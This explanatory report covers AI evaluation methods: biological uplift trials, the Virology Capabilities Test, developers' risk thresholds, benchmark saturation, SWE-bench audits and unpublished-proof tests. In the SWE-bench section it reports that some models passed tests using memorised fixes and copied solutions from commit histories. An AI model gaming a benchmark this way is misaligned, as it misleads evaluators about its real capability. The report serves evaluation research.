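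AISI is also building ranges with active defences, because it expects undefended networks to become so easy that the best models get similar scores. The new ranges will have no scores for comparison at first. AISI could create a baseline by running older models on them before the next major release. Ten runs of each of ten models would cost about $8,500 at $85 a run, provided that their developers still offer them.

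## Control groups for tests of biological risk

AISI's simulated network attack measures what a model can do alone. With biological weapons, evaluators worry more about what a person could do with a model's help, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work. A model's answers alone are weak evidence of that danger, because a person might have found the same explanation in a textbook or video, or might have it and still fail in the laboratory.

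An uplift trial measures how much AI models improve people's performance compared with the internet alone. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same tasks. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. If 30% succeed with a model and 10% without, the model has tripled the success rate. If 30% succeed in both groups, it has added nothing, however good its answers were. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the model.

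### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the methods.

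The model group had 77 people, who could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The internet group had 76 people, and the researchers blocked their access to AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. All participants took a four-hour course in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups.

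The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the study. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board, and the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Staff at the three companies whose models were tested also helped with the design and operations. AI companies benefit from a finding of no uplift, so the precautions against bias matter. The team registered its main outcome before the study began, an independent statistician assigned the groups, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

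The main outcome was completing all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Other results favoured the model group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It did meet that standard among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. However, Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one significant result is weak evidence. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

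### The estimate of 1.4 times

Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices succeed at such a task with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%.

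The interval includes both 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling), so the trial does not show that the models helped, but it does not exclude a doubling either. Hong and colleagues estimate an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit and argue that the trial probably rules out an effect larger than 2.6 times. That upper limit is useful to policymakers, but it depends on treating five quite different tasks as examples of one kind. It also applies only to novices using the models of mid-2025.

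### How many people a trial needs

Based on simulations from a pilot, the researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the central tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Biology experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%, which were also too high. Trial designers have to guess how hard the tasks will be for people, just as test designers have to guess how hard a test will be for models.

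The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with a model. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Suppose a model doubles the success rate from the observed 6.6% to 13.2%:

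*n* = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.0044 ≈ 320

The trial would need about 640 people in total, over four times as many as it had. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. That test would need about 250 people per group. If 640 people each spent 156 hours in the laboratory at $20 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $2 million.

Researchers can learn more from a smaller trial by recording partial progress, as AISI does when it counts the steps of an attack. They could also give participants more time so that more of them finish, or run a larger pilot to estimate the success rate better.

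### Reusing a control group

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, two versions after the newest Claude model in the trial. Such delays are hard to avoid. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that ethical review, the experiments and their interpretation can take weeks to months, whereas AISI's automated tests take one to two weeks at most.

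It would be quicker and cheaper to measure the internet group once and compare each new model's users with it. With 320 people per group, testing four models in separate trials would take 2,560 people, compared with 1,600 if all four shared a single control group.

Any error in the original control group's success rate would then affect every later comparison. Five successes among 76 people are consistent with a true rate from 2.8% to 14.5%. If 13% of a later model's users succeeded, they would seem to have done twice as well as the control group, even if the true rate without AI was also 13%. A larger control group would reduce this uncertainty, but not the errors that arise when conditions change between trials.

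Participants may differ between trials. Hong and colleagues recruited around Boston, and people in the internet group who scored higher on nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. If a later trial attracted stronger reasoners, their ability would be mistaken for an effect of the new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes in its provisional guidance on uplift trials that some organisations might recruit their own employees or only people with a security clearance, who could differ even more from the people of concern.

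The internet changes too, as search engines add AI features and websites publish more text written by AI. Researchers can block chatbots, but they can't easily remove all of this material. Some developers therefore try to limit the control group to the kind of online resources available in 2023. This comparison helps measure how much AI as a whole has added to the danger, but a developer deciding whether to release one more model should compare it with what people can already use, including earlier models.

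Everyday use of AI affects both groups. Members of the control group may have learned from a chatbot before the trial or may consult one at home, and four of the 76 people in the internet group reported some AI use. People with access to models will also become better at using them. In 2025, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. A group that routinely uploaded photographs might get more help from the same models.

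Small changes to the tasks can matter as much. On the second day of the trial, Hong and colleagues relaxed the requirement for moving on from the first task. After the trial, but before they knew which results came from which group, they lowered the standard for success on another task. A later team with different criteria would have to rescore the old results from the original measurements.

The instructions participants receive can affect how much a model appears to help them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of computer-based tasks in which models helped on seven of eight tests. The exception was a virology exercise for which the researchers gave participants the published paper it was based on. On that exercise, the internet group averaged 58% and the model group 53%. The researchers suspect that handing out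 the paper removed the need to search the literature, where a model might have helped.

Later teams can still reuse the tasks, the scoring rules and the laboratory arrangements. They could also recruit a small new control group each time and add the earlier control group's results only if the two groups perform similarly. Several developers could share the cost better by testing their models at the same time against one control group, because the participants, the internet and the instructions would then be the same for all of them.

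Trial records are also useful. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (SecureBio and RAND, November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current models. But better advice does not establish that the same people would have finished the tasks, since they might have misunderstood it, asked different follow-up questions or made manual errors.

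### A written test with an expert baseline

The Virology Capabilities Test is much cheaper to repeat, because developers can compare every new model with an existing expert average without recruiting anyone. SecureBio, a non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety developed it to measure the kind of practical knowledge virologists use when an experiment goes wrong. The original version has 322 questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen experts each answered some of the questions and averaged 22%.

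The experts' score is low partly because of the marking. Each question comes with a list of statements, between 4 and 10 in the version that Zhang and colleagues used, and the answer counts only if it picks out every true one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get all five right on a question with five statements in 0.74⁵, or 22%, of cases. A score of 57% corresponds to 89% per statement. A model can therefore score more than twice as high as the experts while being right about individual statements only 1.2 times as often. (This assumes that mistakes on different statements are independent.)

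The table compares people's scores with those of models from 2025 and 2026.

| Who took the test | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | Original | 5.1% |
| Experts without AI | Original | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | Original | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | Original | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Original | 57% |
| Leading models in May 2026 | Original | 55–61% |
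| Experts without AI | Revised, text only | 21.1% |
| Beam (November 2026) | Revised, text only | 52% |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from a tracking site, TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, and the one for Mythos Preview from *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card. The newest result, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), comes from a version of the test revised in July 2026. Beam answered only the 107 of that version's 279 questions that don't include images, so its score of 52% can't be compared with the earlier scores. It tied for third among 13 models. Smaller models have reached the experts' level too. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that its model scored about the same as the experts on the text-only questions of the original version, and no higher than other open models.

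A model that beats experts on this test may still provide no uplift, because the score measures the model's knowledge, not how much it helps a person. Hong and colleagues chose models for their trial partly because of their results on the Virology Capabilities Test and similar tests, but found no clear benefit in the laboratory. They suggest that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. They also suggest that some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

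Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. Only ten people took the written tests, including the virology one, and a few of them found questions from two other tests online. Even so, the rise from 5.1% to 27.7% on the virology questions is large and shows that people without a scientific background can get useful answers from the models. They did not get the models' full accuracy, however, since models working alone often scored higher than people using them.

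A written test is most informative when a model does badly. A model that scores no better than guessing probably can't give a novice much help in the laboratory, so the developer may not need to run a trial. A high score doesn't establish whether the model could give that help. Leading models now all score well above the experts, so comparing them with the expert baseline no longer provides reassurance.

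### Thresholds set in advance

Developers use such results to decide how strongly to protect a model. In 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with Claude Opus 4. After testing the model, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific or technical education to develop weapons. Anthropic had some evidence of such help, but had not established that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials on acquiring biological weapons had found notable uplift for novices, which contributed to the decision. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers with an uplift trial at the time. Each group in Anthropic's trial had 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to write a plan and did no laboratory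 work.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, uses two thresholds from the company's safety policy. CB-1 covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also judges that the model poses no more risk in this area than the earlier Claude Mythos 5, and therefore applies the same ASL-3 protections as for Claude Opus 4.8.

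These thresholds describe abilities rather than scores, so Anthropic still has to decide what a given test result means. Part of its baseline is another model, so small increases in risk could add up, as with the EU's safe reference models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also warns of this. Comparing models with people avoids this problem because people's unaided ability changes more slowly.

STREAM therefore favours human baselines. Under the standard, developers should report the number and qualifications of the people tested, how much time they had, how much they used, how the evaluators motivated them, and how uncertain their average score is. STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer could meet it in full with a poor test, but readers would then be able to see the problem.

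Under STREAM, developers should also state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered these conditions beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. In the standard's example, an invented company must raise its risk rating if a model meets three of five conditions. One condition is that novices' success rate rises by at least 30 percentage points.

A trial as small as the one in 2025 could show whether that condition is met. The difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7, so an increase of 30 points is very unlikely. But a model that doubled the share of novices who succeed, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would also fall far short of the threshold. A developer that sets a threshold in percentage points should therefore first estimate the control group's success rate, then explain how large an increase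 it would accept at that rate.

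## How fast prepared tests wear out, and tests written after the model is finished

A test prepared in advance can rank new models only until the best ones get nearly the same score. That took about 14 months for the hardest tier of FrontierMath and no more than eight months for ARC-AGI-3. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 widely used text-based tests for the same pattern and compares which kinds last longest. Other researchers try to avoid the problem by choosing test items after developers finish the models.

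### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models perform about equally well but still have room to improve, so a new kind of model might do better. Their definition of saturation doesn't include human performance, because two models can both outperform people and still differ from each other.

They measure saturation with an index based on the gap between the best model and the fifth best. For a score *s* on a test with *n* items, they estimate the uncertainty as:

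standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / √*n*)

The usual formula divides by *n* instead of √*n*. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root because some of the tests are so large that their scores would otherwise seem almost free of error. They then divide the gap between the two scores by its own standard error and convert the ratio *R* into an index between 0 and 1:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √(SE₁² + SE₅²)

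index = e^(−*R*²)

The index is 1 if the models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. A test with an index of at least 0.7 counts as highly saturated. Suppose the best model scores 94% on a test with 400 questions and the fifth scores 90%. The standard errors of the two scores are 5.3 and 6.7 points, so the standard error of the gap is 8.6 points. *R* is 4 / 8.6, or 0.47, and the index is 0.80.

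By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests were highly saturated, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or more. But the count depends heavily on the square root. With the usual formula, the standard error of the gap in the example is only 1.9 points, and the index falls to 0.01. The gap between the best model and the fifth would then be statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, the order of the 60 tests stayed much the same, but only 18% stayed in the same band, out of five. The rest must have moved to a less saturated band, because the usual formula always gives a smaller standard error. The study is therefore better evidence of how the tests rank by saturation than of how many are highly saturated.

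The index also uses the best score so far as the test's limit, however low that score is. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.37%, so the test's index would already have been at least 0.97.

### Which tests last longer

The table summarises how the index varied with the features of the tests.

| Feature | Tests compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private items | 4 private, 56 public | No meaningful difference |
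| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple choice), 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Templates | 14 with templated items, 46 without | No significant difference |
| Language | 16 multilingual, 44 English only | Multilingual tests less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
| Authorship | Experts, crowdworkers or software | Expert-curated tests less saturated at similar ages |
| Size | A few dozen to hundreds of thousands of items | Larger tests less saturated |
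| Age | 1 to 114 months | Older tests somewhat more saturated |

Akhtar and colleagues advise designers not to rely on private items to keep a test useful. But they had only four private tests, so they could hardly have detected a benefit. If private tests saturated half as often as public ones, one of the four might have saturated instead of two. Private items can also prevent contamination, which is why NIST seals its AITE data.

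The result for size is partly built into the index. With the same scores of 94% and 90%, a test with 10,000 items has an index of 0.34 instead of 0.80, because more items make the scores more precise. The added precision is an advantage, but it doesn't mean that models take longer to master a large test.

Among tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the features together. The 43% figure matters more to test designers, who evidently can't count on two years of use. The true figure may be higher, because the study may have missed tests that developers quickly abandoned. It included a test from developers' reports only if the test appeared in at least five of them.

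Expert authorship has the most support of the design choices, although differences in the tests' ages make this comparison uncertain too. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as one of the unsaturated expert-curated tests, but it has since worn out. ARC Prize reports scores of about 98% on the test's first version.

### The supply of hard items

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that people who can write and check hard items are becoming the scarce input in AI testing. Their argument rests on a mathematical model, in which an item's ability to separate the leading AI systems is:

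*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here θ is the item's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the leading systems, and *z* measures, from 0 to 1, how far the item has leaked or developers have optimised for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals capability and falls as the gap between them grows. As *c* rises, the easy items stop separating systems, and somebody has to write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few people can write the hardest. They also expect private producers to spend too little on tests, since most of a good test's benefit goes to others.

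The rising cost is an assumption of the model, so the model isn't evidence for it. Esposito and Zhang also use data on more than 1,000 professionals from the labour platform micro1 to argue that this kind of expert judgment commands a premium. But a premium now doesn't show how costs will change as AI systems improve. Using existing conjectures and checking proofs automatically, as in FrontierMath Erdős, can also reduce the work.

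One way to make a test last is to make it very hard for current models. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) relays advice from Ofir Press, the creator of the programming test SWE-bench, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% when a test comes out. If they already score 80%, the test leaves too little room for improvement. Press also suggests aiming for "−200%", meaning items so hard that models three times as good as today's would still score zero.

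A test so hard that every model fails it can't yet show which models are better. On a 200-item test, a model with a 0.5% chance of solving each item will solve one on average, and a model with a 1% chance will solve two, a difference that could easily be chance. Models with 20% and 40% chances would solve about 40 and 80, a difference very unlikely to be chance. Faulty items are also harder to find when models fail nearly everything, as Epoch discovered with FrontierMath.

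A low starting score doesn't guarantee that a test will last. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started below 1%, but it wore out sooner than FrontierMath's Tier 4, where scores started at 6%. A test with items at many levels of difficulty could distinguish between models from its first day and still leave room for scores to rise, though its designers would have to write more items.

### Faults and contamination in SWE-bench Verified

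Each item in SWE-bench, released in 2023, pairs a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the project's code from before the fix. The model changes the code without seeing the tests used to grade it, and succeeds if all of them pass. Some of these tests failed on correct solutions, and some requests were too vague to have a single right answer.

In 2024, 93 Python developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench items for OpenAI. Three developers reviewed each item independently, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, about double its score on the original with the same harness.

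The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, after rising only 6 points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the test had reached a limit. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%).

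In 49 of the 82, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. In one case, the model was asked to make a program that draws diagrams of code able to read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the request, so a working solution with a different function name failed. In another 26, the tests covered features that weren't in the request. One set of tests checked three bug fixes, although the model had been told about only one bug. The remaining 7 had other faults.

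The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole test. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to the limit. The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the 362 problems outside the audit, which o3 could solve consistently. The tests for those problems may instead be too lenient and pass incomplete solutions.

Some models passed faulty tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6 points on the benchmark. In one of them, from the Django project, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the request didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

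OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, with up to 15 turns to elicit what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the request for some problems. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification code. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model had memorized, so readers can't work out how much contamination raised the scores.

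Faulty tests made contamination more damaging. If a test requires a function name that the request never mentions, a model that memorized the name will pass, while a model that is better at programming but was never trained on the fix will fail. This can make the models' ranking wrong as well as their scores.

### The replacement, SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Its contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI had not yet audited Pro's tasks as it had Verified's. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. It withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

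An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI's researchers, working with AI agents that could run the code, judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Both figures leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% to 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only 66% to 73%, so the best model must have passed broken tasks worth at least 8 to 14 points. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete solutions, and models may have guessed unstated requirements in others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already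 dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

Both versions of SWE-bench reuse tests that programmers wrote to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tests specifically for AI models. That would cost more than collecting items automatically, and it would increase demand for the experts Esposito and Zhang describe. But OpenAI found that AI agents make checking much easier, so designers could run this kind of audit before they release a test.

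### First Proof

Mathematicians often prove small results months before they publish them. First Proof uses such results as research problems to test AI systems while the proofs are still unpublished, so the answers can't be in the training data.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each one, usually with a proof of five pages or less, and they put the encrypted answers online. Anyone could try the questions for a week before the mathematicians released the answers on 13 February 2026. The project had no funding, and none of the organisers worked for or advised an AI company during it. They had no formal grading scheme and said the questions should not yet count as a benchmark.

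The results were hard to interpret. According to the Harvard Department of Mathematics, some submitted solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much of the work AI had done by itself.

For the second batch, four of the organisers set up a nonprofit foundation and ran the tests themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, give the schedule:

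- **March to May:** Mathematicians contributed unpublished problems with proofs of up to eight pages, and another expert checked each proof. In late April the contributors tried the problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, using a service that kept no data. None of these models solved any of the final ten.
- **28 May to 1 June:** The organisers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from university teams, all built on models that were public by 28 May. Each system had 24 hours for the ten problems and no human help.
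- **4 to 8 June:** Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least two experts read each one.
- **10 June:** The organisers published the results.

A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. For two more, the best solution had a promising approach but needed major repairs. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, in metric geometry. The best system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The referees often found that solutions explained routine steps in great detail but skipped over the hardest ones.

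Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund supported the second batch, along with unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI also developed one of the four systems. Blind grading reduces the risk of bias, and the contributors agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September. The organisers also published the solutions, referee reports and logs so other mathematicians can check the verdicts.

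A problem whose proof is unpublished may still resemble published work. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof from an earlier paper by the problem's author. Several of the solutions used that paper's terminology, and even its labels, without citing it. Mathematicians also adapt earlier proofs, so the solutions still count as correct. But they are weaker evidence of original thinking than one system's solution to a problem on random processes, which used an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees.

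### What late tests gain and lose

The K Prize, a programming competition, locks entries before the organisers collect the problems, so entrants can't have trained their systems on those problems. This is a stronger safeguard than First Proof's, which depends on contributors to keep their proofs secret. Locking works only if the entry doesn't change afterwards, so it is harder to apply to a commercial model that its developer can update at any time. Collecting the problems late also leaves less time to check them, which is risky in programming because the tests that come with the problems may have the same faults as those in SWE-bench.

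A test written after the model is finished has two advantages in Esposito and Zhang's terms. Its items have had little chance to leak, and its designers can match the difficulty to current models instead of guessing a year ahead. First Proof's organisers could try candidate problems on the models available at the time, and they dropped two after finding that published work nearly settled them.

The main disadvantage is that the results come too late to affect a release. First Proof accepts only public models, so a developer can't use it to decide whether a new model is safe to release. The second batch took almost three months from its announcement in March to the results. Only 13 of those days came after the cut-off for models, because the organisers already had the rules, the computers and the referees in place. Evaluators could do the same for safety tests by preparing everything except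 the items in advance.

There is also little time to test people. Nature reported that the AI systems fell short of top mathematicians, but no mathematician took the test under the same conditions. Each contributor had solved one problem in their own field, without a 24-hour limit. A problem qualified only if its contributor had solved it, so the human score is 100% by design. A fair baseline would require specialists to attempt other people's problems, and they might well solve fewer than the best AI system did.

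Comparisons over time are weak as well. Abouzaid and colleagues planned a third batch for August to October 2026. If a system solved six problems in June and a newer one solved eight in the autumn, the newer system might be better or the problems might be easier. The organisers could separate these explanations by running the June systems on the autumn problems. They have the code for the university harnesses, but they would need the developers to keep offering the same underlying models. Scores on ten problems are also imprecise, since six out of ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 31% to 83%.

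### Getting more out of saturated tests

Evaluators may be able to keep using an old test if they look at how models solve the items. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AISI and other institutions, examines whether transcripts of correct solutions show differences that the scores no longer show. A transcript contains everything a model writes during a task, including its use of tools and, when available, its reasoning.

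The researchers simulated saturation with existing tests in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. They grouped models by the half-year they were released and used one group as a reference for the next. An item counted as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. The researchers then tried to use the new models' correct solutions to saturated items to predict their separately measured ability on the harder ones.

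The best method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which model seemed more capable. Because the reference models' abilities were known, the researchers could convert these comparisons into an estimate of each new model's ability. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a simple baseline, which is the 5.3-fold reduction the researchers report. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, however, and the typical error fell by a factor of about 2.3.

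The baseline was also easy to beat because it assigned every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which amounts to assuming no progress. Adding the usual half-yearly gain to that average would have made the baseline harder to beat and wouldn't have required any transcripts.

The method worked best in programming, where the squared error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. The improvements in science and mathematics were not statistically significant. The researchers also tested earlier periods in those two fields, and the method failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods they evaluated.

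Companies often keep their models' reasoning private, which could also limit the method. Hiding the reasoning more than tripled the error in programming, cybersecurity and science. Without the reasoning, the method still beat the baseline on all six closed models that the researchers tested on programming. Contamination might mislead the judge too, because a fix memorized from training data can look like skilled work.

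The largest errors came in early 2025, when developers introduced the first reasoning models that the researchers tested. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models from that period and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The judge had only older models for comparison and greatly underestimated the reasoning models. A safety evaluator who relied on this method alone would have been falsely reassured just as models' abilities jumped. Even with a good set of old transcripts, evaluators still need some new items that the latest models find hard.
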